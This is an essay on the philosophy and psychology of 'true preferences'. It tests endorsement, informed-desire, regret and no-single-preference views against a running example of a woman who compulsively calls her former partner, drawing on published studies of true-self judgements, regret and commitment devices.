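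She thinks that goals go wrong more easily than urges, because a person can adopt a goal just by telling herself that she has it. Sheila insists that she wants a job but makes little effort to find one. She lives on loans from friends, who might stop lending if she said otherwise, and she may sincerely believe that she wants a job. A defender of the endorsement view can say that professing a goal isn't the same as endorsing it, and Watson allows for this by requiring that the moment be free of self-deception. That is fair, but an observer would still find it hard to tell Joe from Sheila. It would help to know what each of them does towards the goal when there is nobody to impress.

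Scott Alexander drew a similar distinction in his dispute with Caplan, but he found it awkward to apply to a gay man in a strict religious community. The same case is also a problem for Frankfurt's view.

### Endorsing out of fear or shame

A man belongs to a church that condemns sex between men. He is attracted to men, hates the attraction and prays for it to go away. His desires have the same structure as the unwilling addict's: they conflict, he has a firm second-order volition against one of them, and that one feels to him like an alien force. If the addict really wants to be sober, this man seems to really want to be straight. Many people who accept the first conclusion would reject the second.

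One reason to reject this view is that a person may have acquired his second-order volition through fear of punishment. If adults punish a boy for showing a desire, he has a motive to hide it, which is easier if he also learns to despise it. After some years he may enforce the rule against showing it on himself, without any threat. He then sincerely calls the rule his own conviction, but he holds it because showing the desire used to be dangerous. Someone who tried to help him by satisfying the preferences he reports would be further suppressing the desire he was punished for.

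Watson raises a related worry in his introduction to *Free Will*. He thinks Frankfurt's theory deals well with compulsion but doesn't explain enough about where second-order attitudes come from. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the state conditions people from infancy to be satisfied with their place in society. These people might well have second-order volitions and act on them. Watson admits that the problem also affects his own theory.

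The best reply is that feeling bound by a rule differs from valuing what the rule protects. In his 1975 paper, Watson describes people who were taught as children that divorce is always wicked. As adults they may still recoil from divorce and feel guilty about it, even though they see no justification for staying married. He argues that such people are as detached from their consciences as others are from their appetites. If the religious man's wish to be straight comes only from disgust and dread, it is another urge, and an endorsement theorist has no reason to count it as his real want.

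This reply deals with many cases of shame, but some people can defend the rule. Watson contrasts two men who abstain from sex. One thinks sex is good but that celibacy will be more fulfilling for him, so he knows he is giving something up. The other thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no loss in resisting them. If the second man has a considered theology, his condemnation of sex is among his values on Watson's account, however he came by it.

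A defender of this view could say that the man would change his mind if he were better informed. That may be true, but it means giving up the claim that his actual endorsements settle what he wants. The defender could instead accept that he really wants to be free of his desire for men. This is easier to accept if we remember that what someone wants can differ from what is good for him. His friends could respect his decision not to date men without helping him to hate himself.

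It is also hard to say which origins make a value someone's own. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011), a post on Andrew Sullivan's blog, discusses Mark Pierpont, a follower of the "ex-gay" movement. Noah Millman bets that, from Pierpont's own perspective, the real him is the one in conflict. He thinks Pierpont's desires don't come from the devil and his repression doesn't come from society, because "They both come from him." Millman has a point, since people learn most of their values from others, including the ones that critics of the church would like Pierpont to adopt. Fear seems special, though, because a preference based on it should weaken once the person sees that he is safe. If the caller wants to stop ringing only when her disapproving friend is in the room, the friend should doubt that the wish is the caller's own.

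### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes, as his town has taught him, that helping Jim is stealing. He sets off to turn Jim in, but when he meets two men hunting runaways, he can't do it and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong and blames his own weakness.

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves credit for not turning Jim in. While travelling with Jim, Huck has come to see him as a person like himself. On her account, he is responding to what matters morally, even though he couldn't explain it and his considered judgement tells him he is doing wrong.

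The case is awkward for the view that real wants are endorsed wants. The principles Huck would defend when calm favour turning Jim in, and he blames himself for not doing so. On this view, it seems that he really wanted to betray his friend, which few readers of the novel would accept.

One reply is that Arpaly's argument is mainly about praise, and a motive can do a person credit without being the one he identifies with. This is consistent, but it leaves Huck with a real want that hardly seems his. Frankfurt's later view, that a person makes a desire his own by deciding for it, helps more. Towards the end of the book, Huck writes a letter to tell Jim's owner where Jim is. He thinks about their time on the river, decides that he will go to hell, and tears the letter up. He still believes that helping Jim is wrong, but he has decided to do it, so on Frankfurt's view the wish to help Jim is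 his from then on. This doesn't cover the earlier scene with the two men, when he had made no such decision.

The telephone case can be reversed. Another woman lives with a husband who belittles her. Over breakfast she concludes that a wife's place is with her husband, but most evenings she feels a strong pull to leave and packs a bag. In the morning she is ashamed and unpacks it. Most people who think the caller really wants to stop ringing would probably say that this woman really wants to go. They would be siding with reflection in the first case and with the urge in the second, and in both cases with getting away from a man who treats a woman badly.

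### Whose values decide the question

The philosopher Joshua Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving isn't part of her true self. In a reversed version, Sandra has a visceral aversion to heroin but wishes she could lose it to fit in with her friends, who all use the drug. If rejecting a desire were enough to make it foreign to her, the aversion would be foreign too, but Knobe says that people tend to see it as part of her true self.

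Knobe adds a story in which neither option is better, so that people's views about heroin don't affect their answers. Sandra is a student torn between two subjects. She stays up at night reading about subject A, but whenever she reflects she concludes that she should study B, and she wishes she could stop wanting A. According to Knobe, most people in cases like this see the desire for A as part of her true self, which is the opposite of what we would expect from Frankfurt's theory. His post gives no figures, so the size of the majority is unclear.

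There are better data on the influence of people's values. In 2014 George Newman, Paul Bloom and Knobe published three studies. In one, 130 people read about someone who had changed, for instance by starting or giving up heavy drinking. They said whether the change came from the person's "true self", meaning the deepest part of their being, or from a "surface self" learned from others. They chose the true self more often when the change was for the better. In another, with 201 people, liberals saw more of the true self in changes towards liberal values, and conservatives in changes towards conservative ones.

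Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans, after reviewers had approved the plan. Each participant read about four good changes, four bad ones and four neutral ones, such as switching to a different kind of computer. On average they traced 2.72 of the good changes to the true self, 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones. The effect was about half the size of the original. The political effect, however, was far larger than before. These are the average ratings, on a nine-point scale, of how far a change came from the person's true self:

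| Participants | Change towards a liberal value | Change towards a conservative value |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The tendency to see good at the core of a person is an average, and it didn't hold for every story. When a boss changed for the better, 44% of participants traced the change to his true self, but 59% did so when he changed for the worse, perhaps because people have met bosses who only pretended to be nice.

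These stories don't include which side of himself the person endorses, but those in the third study of 2014 did. Some participants read about a man who felt a strong distaste for gay people but concluded on reflection that homosexuality was perfectly acceptable. Others read about a man who strongly desired other men but concluded on reflection that this was wrong. Liberals tended to say that the first man's considered belief was part of his true self and that the second man's was not, while conservatives tended to say the reverse. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that people look for endorsement when they judge what belongs to someone's true self. Lee and Feldman did not repeat the study, partly because it touches on religion.

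Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, ran five experiments on related judgements. The first gave 54 students a story loosely based on Huck. In one version, a man believes in racial discrimination but sometimes feels a pull towards equality and acts on it, and he wishes the pull would stop. In the other, he believes in equality and feels a pull towards discrimination. Participants rated whether he "actually values" what he is pulled towards, from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement). The average was 4.41 for equality and 6.63 for discrimination, and participants answered similarly when asked whether his true self was drawing him that way. Both men reject their urges, but participants were much more willing to call the good urge a value, though on average they agreed only slightly.

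The other experiments found the same tendency in judgements about happiness, weakness of will and blame. In one, 139 people read about characters who went against their own decisions. On average, they rated an assassin who decides to quit and then kills for money 5.73 out of 9 for weakness of will. In the matching version, an assassin who decides to carry on and then finds he can't kill averaged only 2.74, even though he too had broken his resolution.

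Another experiment, with 327 people, tested Frankfurt's idea more directly by asking whether the character wanted to have his impulse. People's answers to that question didn't explain how much they praised or blamed him, but their answers about his true self did. However, the difference in praise and blame was weak in this sample.

Most of this evidence is correlational, so Newman and colleagues ended with an experiment in which they told 570 people that a character was deep down either good or evil. This changed people's judgements in the expected direction, with a moderate effect on whether they thought he was happy living a bad life (0.53 standard deviations) but hardly any on whether they thought he valued what he was drawn to (0.10). We can be fairly confident that observers' morals affect what they think other people value, but less confident that beliefs about a true self are the reason.

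In *Good Selves, True Selves*, Faraci and Shoemaker call the general explanation the Good True Self theory. They have studied a similar asymmetry in how people praise and blame someone whose deprived childhood left him ignorant of right and wrong, and their results may be a problem for the theory.

Defenders of the endorsement view have some good answers to these objections. Knobe's reversed heroin case isn't an exact mirror image, because Sandra wants to lose her aversion only to fit in, and she may see nothing good about using heroin. In that case she wouldn't value it on Watson's account, so he could agree that the aversion is hers. The story about the two subjects may also hint at outside pressure, since a student who thinks she "ought" to study something she doesn't care about sounds like one with ambitious parents.

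More importantly, these experiments show how people use the phrase "true self", and people could be using it badly. Frankfurt's theory might still be the best account of which desires are a person's own. But much of its appeal comes from the example of the unwilling addict, and if readers side with the addict's wish to quit mainly because they think drugs are bad, the example supports the theory less than it seemed to.

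Another answer is that observers are making a sensible guess. Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* argues that someone who doesn't know another person's deepest moral sense may do best to assume that it resembles her own. This could be reasonable even when he loudly says otherwise, because people on their deathbeds often regret having lived against their own values. That seems right as a starting point, but liberals and conservatives made opposite guesses about the same man, and they can't both have been right. Observers should also revise their guess as they learn more about the particular person, though strong feelings can make this harder. Cullen's *When do circumstances excuse* reports that highly prejudiced participants were much more likely to attribute a sexual encounter between two men to something other than the men's own agency, such as stress.

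So when someone claims to know what another person secretly wants, the claim may express the speaker's own values. The caller's friend can check whether she is doing this by changing the details. Suppose the caller rang her elderly mother every evening, got no pleasure from it, and decided that she should stop. If the friend would then say that deep down the caller wants to keep in touch, she isn't going by what the caller endorses in either case. She may be right that ringing the former partner is bad for the caller and that ringing her mother is good. But she could say so as her own opinion, which the caller could then disagree with.

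## What a person would want on reflection, and what regret shows

Some philosophers and economists think a person really wants what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and thought clearly about them, even if she doesn't want it yet. The man whose church condemns his attraction to men, for example, might stop condemning it himself if he were better informed. On this view, he really wants whatever he would want then.

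### The informed self

Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) gives two examples that make the idea appealing. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but she wouldn't if she knew that they were incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. Someone else has no desire for pineapple, but he would want it if he knew how much he would love it.

The economist John Harsanyi held that in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences", as Heathwood quotes him. By this he meant a person's *true* preferences, which he distinguished from *manifest* ones in an essay in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). Manifest preferences are the ones a person's behaviour displays, including any that come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are the ones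 the person would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Harsanyi also set aside antisocial preferences such as malice. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he used the terms "actual" and "informed" preferences instead.

By this test, the caller's true preference is probably to leave the phone alone. More information would change little, since she already knows what the man will say. But ten at night, when her urge to call is strongest, is a bad time to choose.

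The philosopher Richard Brandt called his procedure for reaching informed desires *cognitive psychotherapy*. As Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, a person repeatedly and vividly pictures every available fact that could affect the desire. The person may use the science of his day, public evidence and logic, but nobody tells him what is good. Brandt counts a desire as rational if the person would have it after this process. Suppose a man dreads dogs because one bit him when he was four. If the dread fades once he has thought often enough about how rarely dogs bite, Brandt would call it irrational.

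Brandt's procedure might also weaken the disgust of the man in the church, if that disgust rests only on an old fear of punishment. But scientific facts may not change a theology he has thought through.

Vivid thinking can also remove desires that nothing is wrong with. A man who kept picturing the bacteria in his wife's mouth might stop wanting to kiss her, but that wouldn't show that he had never really wanted to.

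Another problem is that an informed person may want things that are no use to an uninformed one. Heathwood quotes an example from James Griffin, who might want caviar if he knew all about it and had trained his palate, but would not benefit from being given it now. Peter Railton's solution was to treat the informed self as an adviser. We ask what she would want her actual self to want, given that self's situation, rather than what she would want for herself.

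A fully informed version of the caller might feel no urge to call, and would be happy to spend Sunday evening with the phone beside her. But if she were advising the actual caller, she would remember that the caller does feel the urge, and might tell her to give the phone to her friend.

Heathwood points out that an adviser might not be kind. Griffin's informed self could feel such contempt for people who don't appreciate caviar that he wishes his actual self ill. We could require the adviser to care only about his actual self's good, but that would be circular, because it defines a person's good as what someone who wants his good would want for him. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that the adviser view can't easily achieve everything Railton wanted from it.

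Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, a proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at, applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole. The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, to the extent that they would want the same things.

### Comparing lives that one person couldn't lead

An adviser needs to know what each option would be like, but Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could know this about every option. He gave the example of first kisses. Once a person has been kissed, she can no longer find out what a different first kiss would have been like.

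Whole lives raise the same difficulty. Suppose a woman of eighteen is deciding whether to enter a convent and wants advice from a version of herself who has tried both lives. A nun who entered at eighteen has known no other life, and that is part of what convent life is like for her. An adviser who enters after twenty years of parties and travel will learn only what convent life is like for someone with that past.

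Connie Rosati raised a related worry in 1995. The temperament needed to appreciate a quiet life may make a person a poor judge of an adventurous one, so any temperament we give the adviser favours some lives before she compares them.

One reply is that the adviser could live each life in turn, forgetting the others, and then remember them all at the end. But she would have a particular character when the memories came back, and she would have to judge all the lives from that point of view. A better reply is that we rarely need a perfect comparison. The caller has had many evenings with a call and some without, so she can compare them herself. The objection matters much more to someone deciding whether to enter a convent or have a first child. Sobel himself still thought in 2009 that informed-desire accounts were the most plausible on offer, though he acknowledged that his article left serious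 objections to them unanswered.

### Why idealise?

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that a person's desires determine her good should care about desires she doesn't have. He compares a desire to a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to charge the watch's battery, because there is a correct time and a weak battery may make the watch wrong. But if the time were whatever your watch showed, a weak battery couldn't make the watch wrong, and you would lose this reason for charging it. Similarly, Enoch argues, improving a person's information before consulting her desires makes sense only if there is already a right answer that those desires could get wrong.

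*Ideal Decisions* (2005), a blog post, raises the same problem as a version of a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*. Is something good for me because my ideal self would choose it, or would he choose it because it is good for me? If the second is right, my ideal self is only a good judge of what is good for me, and his desires don't make it good.

Sobel replies that the information is there to tell a person what her options are like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester would clean her palate between flavours, vary the order and make sure she hadn't just brushed her teeth. The tester doesn't need to know in advance which flavour ought to win. In the same way, a person needs an accurate picture of an option before her desire can be a response to it. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines, which may differ from the one she would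 have. Informed desires, Sobel writes, are "more genuinely for their object", and he thinks we usually mean these desires when we talk about what someone "really" wants.

This is a good answer for the woman and her sweetheart, but it works less well for the pineapple. Someone who has no desire for pineapple hasn't mistaken it for something else, and it would be odd to tell him that he really wants some. It would be more natural to say that he would like it. So Sobel's argument gives us a reason to discount some of a person's desires, but a weaker reason to credit her with new ones. Enoch wasn't persuaded either, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

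*On the limits of idealized values* gives another reason for idealising: people can be wrong about what to value. In its example, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot without consciousness. If wanting something were enough to make it worth valuing, Alfred couldn't be making a mistake. But we can explain his mistake without imagining a better-informed Alfred, because he wants there to be a happy puppy and there isn't one.

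### Explaining mistakes with actual desires

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, argues that a theory based on people's actual desires can deal with ill-informed and irrational choices in general. His main example is a thirsty man who wants to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted and will make him sick. Because drinking is clearly bad for him, the usual conclusion is that we should look to what he would want if he knew about the pollution.

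Heathwood instead distinguishes two ways in which something can be bad for a person. It is *intrinsically* bad for him if it is bad in itself, apart from its effects. It is bad for him *all things considered* if his life as a whole would have gone better without it. Suppose the man's desire to quench his thirst has a strength of 5, and being ill would frustrate other desires, such as eating dinner and sleeping through the night, with a total strength of 30. If he drinks, he gains 5 and loses 30, whereas if he doesn't, he loses only the 5, so his actual desires already imply that he shouldn't drink.

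Satisfying an ill-informed desire can still be good in itself, even if its consequences are bad. Heathwood argues for this by comparing only the next few minutes of the man's two possible lives, before any sickness begins. In one he has a parched throat and longs for water, and in the other he has had a drink. Those minutes are better for him in the second life, although the drink later makes him sick.

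The same reasoning applies to a patient who knows he needs the dentist but won't go because he can't face the drill. Staying away satisfies one strong desire now but frustrates many later, when his teeth ache and he can't eat what he likes. If he were going to die straight after the appointment anyway, he would be better off skipping it.

Heathwood also requires that a person still want the thing while he has it. Someone watching late-night advertisements may long for a vacuum cleaner that cuts hair, then lose interest when it arrives. Getting it doesn't satisfy his desire, because the desire is gone. If instead he is delighted with it and can afford it, Heathwood thinks getting it was good for him, wherever the desire came from.

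This approach doesn't require guessing what an informed person would want. In a later example, Heathwood has a severe allergy to cherries and badly wants a slice of cherry pie. He would probably, but not certainly, lose the desire if he fully understood what the pie would do to him. On his account, whether he would lose it makes no difference, because the illness would frustrate his other desires.

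We often don't need an imaginary adviser to work out what a person really wants. The man at the river really wants the water and really wants to be well, but he doesn't know that he can't have both. An observer who does know should warn him. The caller is less like him, because she knows the downsides of calling. We could find out whether calling is bad for her by adding up her desires, but her friend would still have to decide which side of the conflict to call her real wish.

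### Regret at different distances

Nobody can consult a fully informed version of themselves, but regret may be the closest substitute. On Monday morning the caller knows how the call went and no longer feels the urge to make it, so she is closer to Harsanyi's conditions than she was at ten the night before. Sobel describes a similar idea from the philosopher Donald Hubin. When a person gets what she thought she wanted and is disappointed, Hubin takes this as a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake.

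If regret were a sample of one settled view, a person's regrets should stay much the same as time passes. Keinan and Kivetz, in *Repenting Hyperopia*, found that they don't. In one study, they asked 63 travellers and park visitors to recall an occasion when they had to choose between work and pleasure. Some thought of an occasion from last week and others of one at least five years ago. They then rated their regret from 1 (none) to 7 (a lot):

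| Choice | Regret about last week | Regret about five or more years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Chose work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Chose pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The feelings behind the regret changed too. Guilt about choosing pleasure averaged 3.4 for last week and 1.7 for the distant past, while the sense of having missed out by working rose from 2.9 to 4.3.

People who think back five years may recall only the choices that mattered, such as missing a wedding for work, and this could explain part of the difference. A study by Keinan and Kivetz largely avoids this problem. They asked 69 students about their winter break, either the one that had just ended or the one a year earlier. Students agreed or disagreed on a five-point scale with statements such as "I should have traveled more" and "I should have studied more". The average for enjoyment minus the average for studying, working and saving was −0.5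 for the recent break and 0.7 for the earlier one. Among 24 alumni looking back forty years, regret leaned even further towards having had too little fun. The students who had just returned to classes had a special reason to wish they had studied, which shows that their regret depended on their situation when they were asked.

The samples are small, and Keinan and Kivetz compared different people rather than following the same people over time. They accept that long-term smokers and compulsive buyers may regret their indulgences for good reason. The published version, *Repenting Hyperopia* (Kivetz and Keinan, 2006), gives the same explanation, that guilt fades with time while wistfulness about missed pleasure grows.

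Other people can also influence which regrets a person considers. Keinan and Kivetz's *Remedying Hyperopia* describes field experiments in a shopping mall and at Thanksgiving in which thinking about what they would regret in the distant future led people to buy more pleasurable things and to spend more. A shopkeeper could use that finding to sell more without caring what customers really want.

It doesn't follow that people have a settled wish to indulge themselves. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2020), in *Exerting self-control ≠ sacrificing pleasure*, argue that a failure of self-control is a choice that a person expects to regret and that goes against her long-term goals. By that definition, eating a slice of cake needn't be a failure, and spending an evening at the office could be one if it went against a goal of seeing more of her friends.

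### What else regret can mean

People often regret things they did want. A driver takes the motorway because it is usually faster, and sits for two hours behind a crash. She regrets how the trip turned out and wishes she had taken the other road, but she would make the same choice again on the evidence she had.

A man of forty may regret the band name he had tattooed on his arm at nineteen. He wanted the tattoo then and enjoyed showing it to people, but his taste has changed. On Heathwood's account, the tattoo was good for him while he liked it, and it may be bad for him now.

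Regret can also be guilt. The student in Watson's example who stayed out dancing until three may feel terrible the next morning because she thinks responsible people go home early. If Keinan and Kivetz are right, much of that feeling will wear off. Guilt is some evidence of what a person wants when she stands by the rule she has broken, but it can also come from a rule she learned through fear and would be glad to lose.

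Finally, people may express regret because they want to look sorry. Caplan makes this point about alcoholics who want to avoid blame for drinking. The caller also has a reason to sound remorseful when her friend asks about last night, since the friend has been patient with her and might lose patience.

An observer can often tell these kinds of regret apart. She can ask whether the person would make the same choice again knowing only what they knew at the time, and notice whether the regret lasts when it wins no sympathy. She can also watch what the person does before the next occasion.

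### Paying to tie one's own hands

Some people anticipate regret and pay to limit what they can do later. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) report a 2020 experiment on social media use. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and installed an app on their phones that recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, more than half said they had used their phones too much over the previous three weeks.

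One randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app. A limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user couldn't immediately override it. Participants weren't paid to use limits, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them to the end. Average use in this group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

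Another randomly chosen group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less had apparently weakened the habit.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model. They used the 22 minutes as a cautious estimate of the direct effect of self-control problems, then added the effect of habit, since extra use today leads to more use tomorrow. In the model, people without self-control problems would use these apps for 48 minutes less a day, a cut of 31%. If that is right, the time an app records is a poor measure of how much time people wanted to spend on it.

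The estimate depends on economists' definition of a self-control problem as using more of something than you would have chosen in advance. If a woman decides on Sunday to spend half an hour on Instagram on Monday and then spends an hour, the definition gives priority to her Sunday plan and counts the second half-hour as a problem. There is some reason to do so in this case, because many participants also said afterwards that they had used their phones too much. But she isn't bored in a queue with the phone in her hand when she plans her week or when she looks back on it.

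If the planner is right, people should be better off when they follow the plan. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a summary with policy proposals, reports only modest gains. Overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations in the group paid to cut down and by 0.04 in the group with limits, though the second rise was too small to distinguish from chance. Neither group became measurably happier or less anxious, but these results reflect at most six weeks of reduced use. People can also overuse something and still value it highly. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, and cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to its users.

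Individual results varied widely around the averages. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The participants were also volunteers, recruited at the start of the pandemic, and the surveys helped them choose limits to match their ideal use. The limits would probably have had less effect without that guidance.

Smokers have risked their own money in a similar way. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao and a sample of 2,000 smokers. The bank offered a savings account to 781 of them, chosen at random. A smoker paid in money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If he passed, he got his money back, and if he failed, the bank gave it to charity. Smokers who opened an account paid in about $11 on average, or a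 fifth of a month's income.

Of those offered the account, 73% had said they wanted to stop smoking at some point in their lives and 18% that they wanted to stop now, but only 83 people, or 11%, signed up. A smoker who sincerely wants to quit but doubts that he can has a good reason to refuse, since he expects to lose his money. The low sign-up rate therefore doesn't clearly support Caplan's suspicion that most people who say they want to quit don't mean it. (Karlan was president of stickK.com, the website whose small size Caplan cites.)

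The account did help. A year after the offer, the bank gave everyone it could find a surprise test with no money at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the comparison group, whose pass rate was between 9% and 15%, depending on how Giné and colleagues counted the people who weren't tested. Yet 66% of those who signed up had failed at six months and lost their deposits, which tended to be smaller than those of the smokers who passed. In *When Commitment Fails*, a study of savings plans for people on low incomes, savers chose their own plan and the penalty for breaking it, and 55% broke it.

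Signing a contract like this may be weaker evidence than it seems that a person wants to change, and that those who fail were overcome by temptation. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between an unconditional $80 and $80 paid only if they went to the gym often enough in the next four weeks. Nobody could gain money by choosing the condition, yet 64% chose it when the target was at least 8 visits, 49% when it was 12 and 32% when it was 16.

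Carrera and colleagues then offered the reverse, a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only for going *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% chose the condition. A few people might want to exercise less, but about half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. The researchers found no sign that participants had confused the two offers. They attribute the choices to people often misjudging what such a contract is worth to them. When they told some members how much people at the gym tend to overestimate their future visits, fewer of those members chose the contracts to go more. They estimate that people who took those contracts ended up $8 to $19 worse off on average.

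Most members seemed to want to exercise more. Carrera and colleagues measured this by asking members how much a payment for each visit was worth to them. Someone who expects to go 8 times should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8. If she would give up $10 for it, she must also value the push to go more often. On average, members valued each additional future visit at $1.78 to $3.00. But this measure was unrelated to who chose the contracts, so anyone who used the contracts to identify members who wanted to change would often have picked the wrong people.

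Allcott and colleagues think their results are safer, because participants set limits repeatedly over 12 weeks, and those who used the limits more also scored higher on other measures of wanting to cut down. That seems right. If the caller hands over her phone once while her friend looks on, that is weak evidence that she wants to stop. Doing it every Sunday without anyone suggesting it would be much stronger evidence.

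### Whether the later self should win

Even if a person's regret is sincere and she knows all the facts, it isn't clear that her later judgement should override her earlier one. She has found out what happened, but she no longer feels the craving or enjoyment she remembers, and people who have eaten are poor judges of how hungry they were.

The later self isn't neutral either. Someone who spends too much on a July holiday may think the price too high when the bill comes in September, even if she would have thought it fair on the beach, because by then she has only the bill. Plans have the opposite bias. On Sunday it is easy for the caller to decide that she will sit through Monday evening without ringing, because she doesn't have to do it yet.

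A person's later judgements can also conflict, so there is no single one to defer to. The results on work and pleasure suggest that a woman who leaves the office early might regret it next week and be glad of it in five years. If her final judgement settled what she really wanted, the answer would depend on her mood when she made it.

The worst consequence of automatically trusting a person's later judgment is that someone else could change that judgment. Suppose the caller's former partner wears her down over several years until she is grateful to him for having put her in her place. If her later attitude settled what she had wanted, he would have made it true that she wanted his contempt all along. Most people would say that he had changed her, and that her regret on those earlier mornings was the better guide to what she wanted then.

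So the friend needs some reason to trust a particular judgement besides when it was made. In this case the friend has several. The caller has regretted almost every call for months, she predicts the regret and tries to prevent it, and she knows well what the calls are like. The friend would have much less evidence if the caller had regretted one bad call, mentioned it only when asked, and done nothing about the next.

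## The view that there is no single true preference to find

The caller's friend has been looking for the right moment or frame of mind in which to ask the caller what she wants. The friend is assuming that an answer already exists, hidden by urges, shame or ignorance. On the fifth view, the caller may have no settled ranking of preferences. She feels an urge at ten at night, makes a judgement at breakfast and has a regret on Monday, and which of these the friend should go by depends on why the friend is asking.

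### The rational person inside

Economists faced this problem when experiments showed that people's choices often don't fit any one ranking. *The Precarious Case of the True Preferences* (Špecián, 2019) retells a story from the economist Richard Thaler, whose dinner guests were spoiling their appetites with a bowl of cashews. Thaler hid the bowl in the kitchen and everyone was happy. If choices reveal preferences, he had made his guests worse off, because they had chosen to eat the nuts. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein concluded that governments and other institutions may steer people towards choices that leave them better off "as judged by themselves", as long as every option stays open.

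Špecián notes that this programme needs true preferences, because a choice can be a mistake only if it fails to match one. To find them, some economists list warning signs that a choice may not reflect what someone wants, such as accepting a default, having little experience or being swayed by marketing. Others recommend relying on choices that are informed, considered and active, and on long-run choices where people are impulsive. Špecián replies that few choices would pass a strict version of these tests, and that any line between enough experience and too little would be arbitrary. He also suspects that what people say about their long-run wishes may reflect what sounds respectable more than what they want.

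Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden made a deeper criticism in 2016, arguing that behavioural economists picture a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. When someone's choices conflict, the economist blames the shell and tries to work out what the agent inside would have chosen. They called this "preference purification" and objected that nobody has shown that the inner agent exists.

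Suppose a diner takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit when the fruit is. With unlimited information, attention and willpower, she would know how much sugar the cake contains and that its position affects her. She still wouldn't know from this which she feels like eating, and the cake may still look more tempting from the front. If her choices involve no error, there is nothing to correct that would produce a single ranking. The argument doesn't apply to plain mistakes, such as drinking from a river without knowing that it is polluted.

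Sugden proposes valuing opportunity instead of reconstructing preferences. People have an interest in being able to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their wants change from day to day for no good reason. A café that offers both cake and fruit serves that interest, and nobody has to work out which one the diner "really" prefers.

This seems a sensible rule for cafés and much of economic policy, but it is less helpful when someone wants fewer options. When Allcott and colleagues let phone users set time limits, most did, and the caller hands over her phone on Sundays. Sugden could say that the chance to lock a phone away is one more opportunity. But at ten o'clock the friend has to choose between respecting the choice the caller made that afternoon and giving her the option she asks for now.

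### Answers that depend on the question

The way someone asks about a preference sometimes helps to create it. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked 173 students to choose between imaginary bets, presented in pairs. One bet in each pair offered a good chance of a modest win, and the other a smaller chance of a large one. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs were almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94.

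Later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone with a single ranking should ask more for the bet she chose. Yet 127 of the students, or 73%, put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people naming a price start from the size of the prize and don't adjust far enough for the odds, while people choosing between bets give more weight to the chance of winning. They later found the same pattern among gamblers staking their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

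Suppose a student values a long shot at $7 and a safer bet at $4, but would rather have the safer bet. She should be willing to buy the long shot for $7, swap it for the safer bet and sell that for $4, which leaves her $3 poorer. Her prices and her choice may both be sincere, so we can't use sincerity to tell which bet she really prefers.

The friend's questions could likewise produce some of the feeling the caller reports. If asked "Do you still miss him?", the caller may think of the good years and feel that she wants to ring. If asked "Do you want to be spoken to like that?", she may think of last night and feel that she doesn't.

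### Fire and cryonics

Scott Alexander takes a similar view of much larger choices in *Secrets of the eliminati* (2011). Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Its supporters sometimes argue that anyone who would run out of a burning building must strongly dislike death, so people who say they accept death and don't sign up are violating their own revealed preferences. Alexander replies that not signing up is a revealed preference too, so one could equally argue that people who refuse cryonics don't much mind dying and shouldn't bother to run from a fire.

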